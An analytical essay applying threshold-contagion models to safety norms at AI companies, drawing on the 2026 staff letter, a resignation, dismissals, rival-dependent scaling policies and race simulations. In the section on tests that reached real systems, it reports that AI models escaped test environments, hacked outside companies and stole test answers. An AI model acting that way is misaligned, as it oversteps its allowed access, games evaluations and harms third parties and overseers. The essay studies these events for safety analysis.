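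Signers were probably concentrated in certain groups, though. thezvi thought the organisers had focused on senior people, and the list is full of research and safety staff. If 400 of Anthropic's 533 signers worked in research groups totalling 1,200 people, then a third of the people in those groups signed, compared with about 3% of everyone else. Many research teams would then be at a threshold that the company as a whole, at 10%, seems far from reaching.

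#### Growth after the launch

Growth in the public count slowed from the first day, whereas under a threshold model we would expect it to accelerate as more teams reached their thresholds.

| Date | Signatories | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | – |
| 29 July | 1,224 | 90 |
| 30 July | 1,273 | 49 |
| 2 August | 1,324 | 51 |

The later totals come from thezvi, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) and Willison. In October, three former employees put the number of signers from OpenAI at 394, up 19% from 330 in the first copy over two months earlier.

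This counts against the idea that the published list set off a large new cascade, but it is much weaker evidence about how the first 1,134 people came to sign. The organisers collected those names before the launch, and according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating. If there was a cascade, it probably happened in the days or weeks before the launch. As in 2023, no public count covers that period, which is the most informative part of the curve.

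The site lists chief executives, founders and chief scientists near the top, which suggests that the names are ordered by prominence rather than by when people signed. The list therefore can't be used to tell whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed before most of the staff or after them. The difference matters because many employees may have been following a leader if he signed before them, while he may have been responding to the employees if he signed later.

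#### Permission, shock and hiring

Executives signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it, so their employees could sign without defying anyone. At Meta, the chief scientist signed on the same day that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported. The company whose leaders were keenest had the largest share of signers. This pattern is as consistent with employees following orders, or at least having permission, as it is with contagion.

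Anonymous signatures are a rough check on how risky people thought signing was. Of the 1,134 entries in the copy, 267 have no name.

| Company | Anonymous signers | Share of the company's signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 128 | 24% |
| Google | 67 | 35% |
| OpenAI | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 11 | 18% |

Meta's share of anonymous signatures is lower than Anthropic's, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of the boss were the main reason for anonymity. But the most worried people at Meta may not have signed at all, and 11 is a small number. Anonymity also weakens any influence within teams, because an anonymous signature raises the total that everybody sees, but the signer's teammates can't tell that it came from their team.

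A shared shock is another strong alternative to contagion as an explanation. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One Meta engineer cited the incident as a clear warning sign when signing. An event like this can change minds in every company in the same week, regardless of who works with whom.

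Hiring could also explain much of the gap between Anthropic and the other companies. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic grew from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four fifths of its staff had joined in the previous 21 months. People who worry about the pace of AI may well prefer to work there, in which case they would have arrived with that worry rather than picked it up from colleagues.

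The signers' comments fit the common-knowledge account better than the growth figures do. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the labs can all see that the others want to slow down too. These are two comments out of 70, and people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones. Still, the comments show that some signers saw the list mainly as a way to inform one another, which is the role of a visible poll in the model.

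### A resignation over release culture

David Robinson's resignation essay, published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, is about how OpenAI works, which makes it more relevant to unsafe norms than letters about what staff want. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its preparedness framework (the policy that sets out how it handles severe risks) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

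According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), OpenAI relies heavily on "iterative deployment", which Robinson describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson thinks this is no longer good enough, wants safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care needed. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

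The group-threshold model suggests an obvious explanation for this. Someone who works on 12 launches meets many launch groups, rather like person 8 in the small lab, but as the only advocate of caution in each group, they would be below the threshold every time. We would then expect even an experienced, well-connected person to fail to change how launches work, which is roughly what Robinson describes.

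But iterative deployment is OpenAI's company strategy, so a new team would follow it from its first day without first seeing three colleagues do so. Orders explain the pattern more simply than contagion does. Drift through repeated success, the mechanism behind the normalisation of deviance, might also play a part if a dozen launches without a disaster made each new one easier to approve. And releasing a system with plans to improve its safeguards later can comply with every written rule, so it isn't the same practice as launching before the required tests finish.

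The essay is also only one person's account, and people who resign in protest are bound to be among the most dissatisfied. OpenAI disputed the substance of the essay in its reply, but that disagreement is about whether the company is careful enough. Neither document contains information about how any particular habit spread.

In the model, a careful member's resignation can lead the rest of the team to accept early launches. In a team of nine with a group threshold of 35%, three early launchers make up 33% of the team, so the team doesn't accept the practice. If one careful member resigns and isn't replaced, the early launchers become three of eight, or 37.5%, and the team accepts it. A resignation that warns the public may therefore make things worse within the team, at least until a like-minded replacement arrives.

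### Three dismissals and a dispute about norms

In the same week, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It didn't link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to contact with METR, the outside research group that audited it. The company has not disclosed the specific reasons.

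Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they acted within the working norms of the time and worry that those norms are shifting. If conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, they write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation. According to Forlini, Korbak says that OpenAI gave the reason for the firing verbally, not in writing, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when it was no longer needed, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring,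 and says that senior people at OpenAI knew about this and supported it. All three deny leaking to the press. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes.

The two sides may partly be talking about different things, since OpenAI refers to procedures and policies while Korbak and colleagues refer to norms. Conduct can be normal among the safety researchers who work with outside auditors and still break a written rule. Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. People who can't find a clear rule tend to look at what their colleagues do, so a group might well form its own norm in these conditions. No public evidence establishes that this happened, and OpenAI's account,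 if correct, would explain the conduct without any shift in norms.

A dismissal can make speaking up seem riskier to everyone who hears about it, without any chain of person-to-person influence. The effect on a team could be large even if nobody's opinion changed. Suppose four members of a nine-person team have doubts about a launch, and the team will delay it only if at least three people say so. If each doubter has an 80% chance of speaking up, at least three will do so about 82% of the time. If that chance falls to 30%, at least three will speak up only about 8% of the time. The remaining doubters will also hear fewer objections and may conclude that their colleagues have stopped worrying.

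Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. This matches the prediction, but they have a stake in the dispute and offer no measurements. Forlini's report is weak evidence against the prediction, since it describes people arguing about the dismissals both inside OpenAI and on social media. Not all staff have gone quiet, then, although those who are arguing may be keeping doubts about the next launch to themselves. A count of concerns raised at launch reviews before and after 1 October would be far better evidence than either account.

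These cases also overlap more than they seem to. Robinson, Korbak, Wang and Balesni all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and in their own letter, the dismissed researchers credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", which the petition made popular. Treating the letter, the resignation and the dismissals as separate confirmations of the model would count some of the same people more than once, at the same company and in the same few months.

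### Signing a letter and skipping a test

A thousand signatures from AI company staff are weak evidence of how many safety tests staff skip, or of whether the habit spreads, though signing and skipping may both involve thresholds. Signatures are counted and usually public, so each new name can encourage the next person to sign. But someone who skips a safety test often has a reason to hide it, so colleagues may never see the example and outsiders can't count it.

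Even for the letters, a company's total can't show whether signers influenced one another. Thirty signers could be scattered across thirty teams or make up most of five teams, and a group threshold could explain only the second pattern. To tell these patterns apart, researchers would need to know each signer's team and when they signed. For skipped tests, they would also need release records showing who approved what.

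## What the record shows between AI companies

AI companies watch one another's launches much as colleagues watch one another, so we can also apply the model to companies. The group is then five companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and an adopter is a company that follows a practice, such as releasing models before their safety reports are ready. This version leaves out what happens inside each company, so it works best for decisions that chief executives make themselves.

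In a group of five companies, as in a five-person team, one member's change moves the share of adopters by 20 percentage points, so thresholds of 21% and 40% both mean two companies. The analyst's choice of which companies to include can matter more than the exact threshold. If two of the five have adopted a practice, adding a Chinese developer that hasn't lowers the share from 40% to 33%, and the group no longer meets a 35% threshold for accepting the practice.

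The critical-mass calculations don't help here because they average over hundreds of groups, and there is only one AI industry. One chief executive's odd decision could settle what the whole industry does, whereas one team's odd decision hardly matters in a large company. But companies write policies down. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that depend on what their rivals do, while a launch team is unlikely to record how many colleagues would have to skip the tests before it skipped them too.

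### Policies that depend on rivals

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cases where another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

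As a threshold rule, this clause has a threshold of one rival out of four. It permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards but does not require it to, and the safeguards must stay above the rival's level. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the careless rival's rate 4, OpenAI may choose any level above 4. If every company had the same clause, they could all drift down towards 4, and the least careful company would in effect set the minimum for everyone.

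The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks if several companies rely on it. Suppose someone who wants help with a weapon tries all five companies' models. The careless company's model helps half the time, and each of the others helps 1% of the time, so the person succeeds about 52% of the time. If one careful company relaxes its safeguards until its model helps 10% of the time, the figure rises to 56%. If all four do, it rises to 67%. Each company adds three to five percentage points, which it might not consider meaningful, but together they add 15.

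OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The timing could be read less charitably. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

The clause may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI has to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause.

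In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause, regardless of what its competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It contains three commitments that depend on competitors, two of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or help to double the pace of AI progress.

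| Rule | What rivals must do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weaker rival | At least one releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within limits |
| Anthropic, in the lead | None has a highly capable model or will have one soon | Anthropic delays as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | All that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Anthropic delays as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
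| Anthropic, better safeguard | At least one has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

The careful-rivals rule has a threshold of 100%, so Anthropic has made no promise to delay if three of four competitors have contained the risk and the fourth hasn't. One careless company can therefore both permit OpenAI to relax and release Anthropic from this commitment. Uncertainty makes the condition even harder to meet, because Anthropic requires strong evidence about every competitor. If all four were careful and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of confirming this for each, it would have only about a 41% chance of confirming it for all four.

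Anthropic says it eased its safety restrictions because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

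In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. This objection is about contagion, because a retreat by the company best known for such promises could make it easier for others to retreat. An Anthropic insider replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed to an earlier description of such policies, which promised delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read that as applying only if others delayed too. The insider is probably right that Anthropic had left itself a way out, but most people would have understood the old pledge as a promise to stop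 even if others didn't.

The conditional commitments may soon matter in practice. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, which is also the threshold for a "highly capable" model. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. METR had already judged it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed it, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

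Anthropic then went further than a conditional rule would suggest. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause even when its policy did not require it. Its written thresholds are therefore a minimum and a poor predictor of what it will do.

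Whether Anthropic was the first company to pause depends on the definition. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some work on Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. If any safety pause counts, two of the five companies have paused, or 40%. If only holding back finished models from general release counts, Anthropic may be the only one, or 20%. A threshold of one third would lie between these figures.

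### Late and missing safety reports

Leading developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, with each major model. In 2025 several of these reports were late or missing. OpenAI launched its deep research tool in early February and published the system card about three weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published a model card in mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

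These dates fit a group threshold, with one company in February, two by March and three by July. But three companies in six months would fit almost any explanation. The reasons the companies gave don't suggest imitation. Google described its release as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Neither argued that others were doing the same, although a company would be unlikely to say so publicly.

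Competition is a simpler explanation for delayed reports than imitation. If a report takes three weeks longer to finish than the model, a company that thinks a rival is about to launch gains three weeks by releasing the model first, even if no other company has ever done so. Imitation would add to this explanation only if earlier delays made later ones easier to defend. To test this, an analyst could compare launches under similar competitive pressure and check whether companies published later after a rival had delayed a report without consequences.

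In at least one important case, a more recent report was prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) covered the release early on 4 September in Japan, when it was still 3 September in California. Part of the reason may be California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices align with that law and with the European Union's code of practice.

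The law, like an order inside a company, should have made the companies it covers start publishing their cards on time at around the same date. Gradual improvement before it took effect would point to imitation or public criticism instead. One punctual card isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A card can also be on time and still omit the tests outsiders most want to see.

### Tests that reached real systems

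In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, about the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's agents had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, after escaping their locked test environment. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

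Incidents at four companies became public within about two months, but the timing of these disclosures does not show that the accidents themselves spread between companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies had a reason to search their own logs, and a company that found something could admit it without being the only one. Disclosure may therefore have spread by example, even if the accidents did not.

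Companies might have copied a careless way of testing from one another, but the known causes of these accidents don't look copied. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had connected its tests to the internet while the models' instructions described a simulation. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's were in an environment that was open by mistake. This difference makes it less likely that a single faulty tool caused both accidents, but a shared contractor could still have set up tests badly in more than one way. To check for a shared contractor, an analyst would need to know who built and ran each test.

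A shared change in the models seems more likely. Suppose each company runs 200 hacking tests a year and sets up 1% of them badly enough to leave a way out. If models never take it, nothing happens, and the companies may come to think their precautions are good enough. If new models take it half the time, each company will have about one incident a year without becoming more careless. Leading companies reached similar capabilities at about the same time and tested for the same skills, so their incidents would also start at about the same time. Competition may have added to the haste, but the incidents can be explained without it.

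OpenAI's response could test the last of Anthropic's rules. OpenAI now requires close monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. Under that last rule, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match OpenAI's monitoring if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it costs OpenAI.

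### Models in which developers copy the winner

Amodei believes that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This resembles a threshold, since a company responds only after several candidates have rejected it. Amodei adds that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures.

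A family of mathematical models covers both competition and unequal influence. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes the basic version, in which developers race to build a powerful AI system and choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed this race on networks. Precautions take time and money. A developer that ignores them moves s times as fast, but a disaster destroys its gains with probability p. Developers compete in pairs, and the first to finish takes the prize. If both finish together, they share it.

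The next table gives each developer's average winnings when the prize is much larger than any income along the way. Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A value of 1 is what a safe developer would earn per round if it won the whole prize.

| Pairing | Disaster risk 50% | Disaster risk 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe against safe | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 |
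| Unsafe against unsafe | 0.375 | 0.225 |

At a risk of 50%, this is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but each does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. There is no threshold, because no number of safe rivals would make it worthwhile to be safe.

At 70%, a company that competes with four others in turn does best to be safe only if all four are safe. If three are safe and one isn't, being safe earns 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, while being unsafe earns 3 × 0.45 + 0.225, or 1.575. If all four are safe, being safe earns 2 and being unsafe earns 1.8. This threshold is much like Anthropic's careful-rivals rule. Conditional promises to slow down make the most sense in a race like this one. If the true situation is closer to the 50% column, a company that keeps such a promise gives up an advantage.

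Cimpeanu and colleagues don't have developers work out the best choice. At each step, a randomly chosen developer A compares itself with a randomly chosen neighbour B and copies B's approach with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B))),

where f_A and f_B are their total winnings and β is how strongly success matters. The better B has done, the more likely A is to copy it. In a population where everyone competes with everyone, and with the same speed advantage, safety is better for the group once the disaster risk exceeds about 33%, but unsafe development still tends to win until the risk reaches about 78%.

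Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated populations of 100 to 1,024 developers. When every developer had the same number of neighbours, unsafe development was about as common as in a fully connected population. When a few developers, or hubs, had far more neighbours than the rest, unsafe development was much less common over most of the range simulated. The researchers then made the best-connected developers permanently safe, one after another. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, making the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe. This happened even where the risk was low and faster development would have been better for everyone.

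This result gives some support to the hope that one leading company can improve the industry, but it depends on how the model measures success. Developers add up their winnings from every neighbour, so hubs can earn more simply by competing more often, and others then copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided winnings by the number of neighbours, most of the benefit of unequal connections disappeared. The number of companies matters too. Developers in the unequal networks had four neighbours on average, but if five companies all watch one another, each having four neighbours makes the network fully connected, and the benefit didn't appear in fully connected networks. A real company could still have more influence because of its size or reputation, but the model would need to represent that separately.

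Unlike the copying rule, a group threshold would keep a single company from spreading either unsafe or safe practices to the rest of the industry. Suppose one of five companies drops its precautions and does so well that any company comparing itself with it copies it. Under the copying rule, there is at first a 20% chance at each step that a safe company makes that comparison, and all five are unsafe after about 17 steps on average. With a group threshold of 40%, the other four don't follow, because one company is only 20% of the group. For the same reason, one careful company would have no effect on four careless ones.

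The simulations also leave out the kind of policy that OpenAI and Anthropic have written. Each simulated developer is always safe or always unsafe until it copies another, and none bases its precautions on how many rivals are taking them. Cimpeanu and colleagues expected that adding developers that do this would matter little in a short race and more in a long one, at least where all developers are equally connected.

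## Choosing where to intervene

A company that wants its launch teams to wait for their safety tests can persuade some staff to set an example, change who is on the teams, or make early launches harder. The group-threshold model helps compare these options, although the evidence comes mostly from simulations, hospitals and village campaigns.

### Whom to convince first

Suppose everyone at a company launches early, and managers have time to persuade four engineers to wait. They could choose all four from one nine-person team or one from each of four nine-person teams. Under the smooth rule, i adopters in a team of m people convert the others at a total rate of λi^ν(m − i). With ν = 1, the scattered engineers convert colleagues at a combined rate of 32λ, compared with 20λ for four on one team. With ν = 2, adopters reinforce one another, so four on one team convert colleagues at 80λ, while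 the rate for the scattered engineers stays at 32λ.

In large random populations, St-Onge and colleagues compared choosing the people who belonged to the most groups with filling part of selected groups. When people belonged to similar numbers of groups, filling groups started the spread faster once ν reached about 2, and up to 100 times faster when ν was about 4. When a few people belonged to far more groups than the rest, choosing those people was better until ν reached about 2.8. The coupon experiment corresponded to a ν of about 2.6, where the better strategy depends on how unevenly memberships are spread, so a company would need to know this before choosing.

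Filling a whole group with starters wastes effort, because nobody in it is left to persuade. The initial speed per starter is proportional to i^(ν−1)(m − i), so the best number of starters for a nine-person team is four or five at ν = 2 and seven at ν = 4. St-Onge and colleagues also found that the largest groups were the best places to start, but their rule assumes that influence depends on the number of adopters. If it depends on the share of adopters instead, then at ν = 2 a half-filled group gives the same speed per starter whatever its size. St-Onge and colleagues chose starters to maximise the initial speed. When one strategy gave a clearly faster start, the contagion also spread through the population faster, but when two strategies were nearly equal, the one with the faster start didn't always stay ahead.

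Under the two-threshold rule, the best-connected people can be a poor choice of first adopters. In the twelve-person lab, only persons 4, 5 and 8 belong to two groups. With a group threshold of 40% and a personal threshold of 50%, if those three start a practice, it stops at eight people because the research group still has only one adopter. If persons 1, 2 and 9, who each belong to one group, start it instead, all twelve people adopt it.

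In *Hyper-cores promote localization and efficient seeding in higher-order processes*, Mancastroppa, Iacopini and colleagues (2023) looked for starters in hyper-cores, sets of people who share many large groups. To find one, an analyst discards groups below a chosen size and removes anyone left in fewer than, say, three groups. Removing people shrinks the remaining groups, so the analyst repeats both steps until nothing changes. In simulations of the naming game on records of who sponsored bills in the US Congress, a committed minority of 2.68% could overturn the established name if its members were chosen at random, but 0.64% was enough if they came from the deepest cores. On email records, the figures were 1.53% and 0.31%. But when the ranking of people gave more weight to common group sizes, the email figure rose from 0.31% to 1.3%, hardly better than random choice.

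In the simulations in *Beyond Individual Influence* (2026), by contrast, spreading the starters out worked better than concentrating them in dense communities, particularly when they were only 3% or 5% of the population. This happened even though people needed agreement from four contacts, which ought to favour dense communities. But everyone else began undecided, which resembles introducing a new format for test reports more than ending early launches, where starters have to overcome an existing habit.

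In the model of *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), finding the best starters is NP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly for every large network. A practical approach is to simulate a few plausible lists of starters on the company's own groups and compare the results.

Where to start depends partly on how small groups are nested inside larger ones. *Optimality in group-driven social dynamics on hypergraphs* explains why spread was easiest when about half the possible pairs were nested inside groups of three. A trio influences its last member only when the other two have adopted, and a nested pair can supply the second adopter. But a nested pair doesn't carry the practice to a new trio, so too much nesting cuts the trios off from one another. This result came from a case where each person belonged to three trios and six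 pairs. When each person belonged to twelve pairs, or when memberships were very uneven, full nesting worked best because there were still enough links between trios. The model covers only pairs nested inside trios, so its results may not hold for a nine-person team.

*A triadic approximation reveals the role of interaction overlap* (Burgio, Gómez and Arenas, 2023) found that a behavior takes off more easily when people who interact in pairs also interact in the same groups, but it usually ends up with fewer adopters because people keep meeting others who have already adopted it. A company might therefore start a safe practice among people who work together both in pairs and in a larger team, then recruit other people to start it elsewhere.

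Starting with the people who already half agree, as managers will probably be tempted to do, can fail where starting with the most reluctant would succeed. Suppose ten engineers launch early. Two of them would start waiting once 3 colleagues were waiting, two once 4 were, and so on up to two who need 7. The company can persuade three of the ten to wait unconditionally. If it picks the three most willing, nobody follows, because everyone left needs at least 4. If it picks the three least willing, everyone follows. Three picked at random win over everyone in 110 of the 120 possible cases.

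Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, studied this choice using models of campaigns against female genital cutting. They proved that if everyone approached agrees to change and everyone is connected, targeting people at random produces at least as much knock-on change as targeting willing people, and targeting resistant people produces at least as much as targeting at random. But in their field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. If each of the three most resistant engineers had a 50% chance of agreeing, all three would agree only one time in eight, and otherwise nobody would follow. Random choice worked best when like-minded people clustered together, because it placed some starters in each cluster.

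### Who stays on the team

A team can cross its threshold when someone resigns, even if nobody changes their mind. In a team of eight with three early launchers and a threshold θ of 40%, if one objector leaves, the early launchers' share rises from 37.5% to 43% and the team accepts the practice. The four remaining objectors then adopt it too if they belong to no other group.

One departure matters only near the boundary. With a adopters in a team of m, losing one objector tips the team if

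a/m < θ ≤ a/(m − 1).

At a θ of 45%, this team would not tip if one objector left, but it would if two did. If the threshold is a fixed four adopters, the team would not tip however many objectors left.

An equally careful replacement brings the share back to 37.5%, but has to arrive before the team accepts early launching. If the company leaves the seat empty for three months, the next hire may join a team where everyone launches early. Losing someone who sits on four launch teams removes an objector from each, so one resignation could tip several teams at once. A person resigning in protest could reduce this risk by staying until a successor starts attending the meetings.

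Dismissals change the count in the same way and may also silence the objectors who remain. Whether OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 tipped any team would depend on which launch groups the three people belonged to and how close those groups were to their thresholds. Dismissing the people who started an unsafe practice may achieve little once it has spread. If the three people who first launched early leave the team of seven after it has tipped, the other four still launch early.

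Moving objectors into a separate safety team can have the same effect as losing them. Suppose two product teams of eight each have three early launchers, and the company transfers two objectors from each into a new safety team. Early launchers are now half of each product team, so the remaining members start launching early too. The number of early launchers rises from 6 to 12, while the four people on the safety team keep waiting.

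Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, analysed a related danger in an organisation with an exposed group and a more resistant one. In their example, if the groups were isolated from each other, each new wrongdoer would recruit about 1.3 others in the exposed group and 0.6 in the resistant one. If influence flows equally within and between the groups, each new wrongdoer recruits an average of 0.95 others, and small outbreaks die out. Once more than about 65% of influence stays within each group, an outbreak can sustain itself. But mixing is not always safer. If the exposed group's figure were 1.6, the average would be 1.1, and even complete mixing would not prevent an outbreak.

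A separate safety team makes sense if it can block a release, or if its members can object more freely under their own manager. Its members could also keep seats in the launch groups. A safety researcher who belongs to the safety team and one launch group will follow the launch group if their personal threshold is 50% or less. With a higher threshold, they will hold out while the safety team is still waiting. The arrangement therefore works best with people willing to disagree with half of their groups.

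### Making early launches harder

A mandatory check can take the decision away from the team. If the release software won't publish a model until every test has a recorded result, the number of members who favour launching early no longer matters. A weaker rule might require a written reason for each missing test, which raises the threshold θ by making it harder to go first. In groups of eight, requiring three adopters instead of two raises the critical mass from 1.3% to 8.3%. A rise in θ has no effect unless it is large enough to require another adopter.

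Hospitals have tried mandatory checks on a large scale. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the team confirm key points aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues, which covered about 3.6 million patients in Scotland before the checklist and 1.8 million after it. The checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Mortality was falling by 0.003% a year beforehand and by 0.069% a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and non-surgical patients saw no such improvement. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so other measures may explain some of the fall.

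Results elsewhere were mixed. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact* reports almost 30% lower odds of death at a Chilean hospital but no significant reduction in deaths or complications in Ontario. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, William Berry and colleagues say results vary because the checklist requires surgical teams to change their behaviour. They developed a twelve-part programme for South Carolina's hospitals instead of just distributing a form.

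Staff may also follow a check without taking it seriously. According to *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers*, hospital staff used checklists less faithfully when they saw them as "add ons". At an AI company, warning signs would include tests marked as passed within seconds of finishing and a check that never delays a release. Hospitals can judge a checklist over thousands of operations, but an AI company has few major launches to learn from. It could instead plant known faults in test results and count how many the reviewers catch.

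Protecting people who object is another way to make early launches harder. In the earlier example, a delay required three objections, and each of the four doubters had a 30% chance of speaking up, so the team delayed only about 8% of the time. Protection that doubled each person's chance of speaking up to 60% would raise the chance of a delay to 48%. Letting a single objection trigger a delay would raise it to 76%, even if each person's chance of speaking up stayed at 30%.

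The drawback of that rule is false alarms. If each of nine members has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound release, there is a 37% chance that at least one will object, but less than a 1% chance that three or more will. A team that faces pointless delays at about every third launch may start punishing objectors informally. One objection could instead trigger a two-day review by people outside the team. If objections become less frequent, releases may be improving or people may be afraid to speak, so the company should also survey staff anonymously about doubts they kept to themselves.

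American aviation offers a partial precedent. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional rule-breaking to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. But this protects people who report after a flight, while an AI engineer who questions a release date needs protection from the managers who set it.

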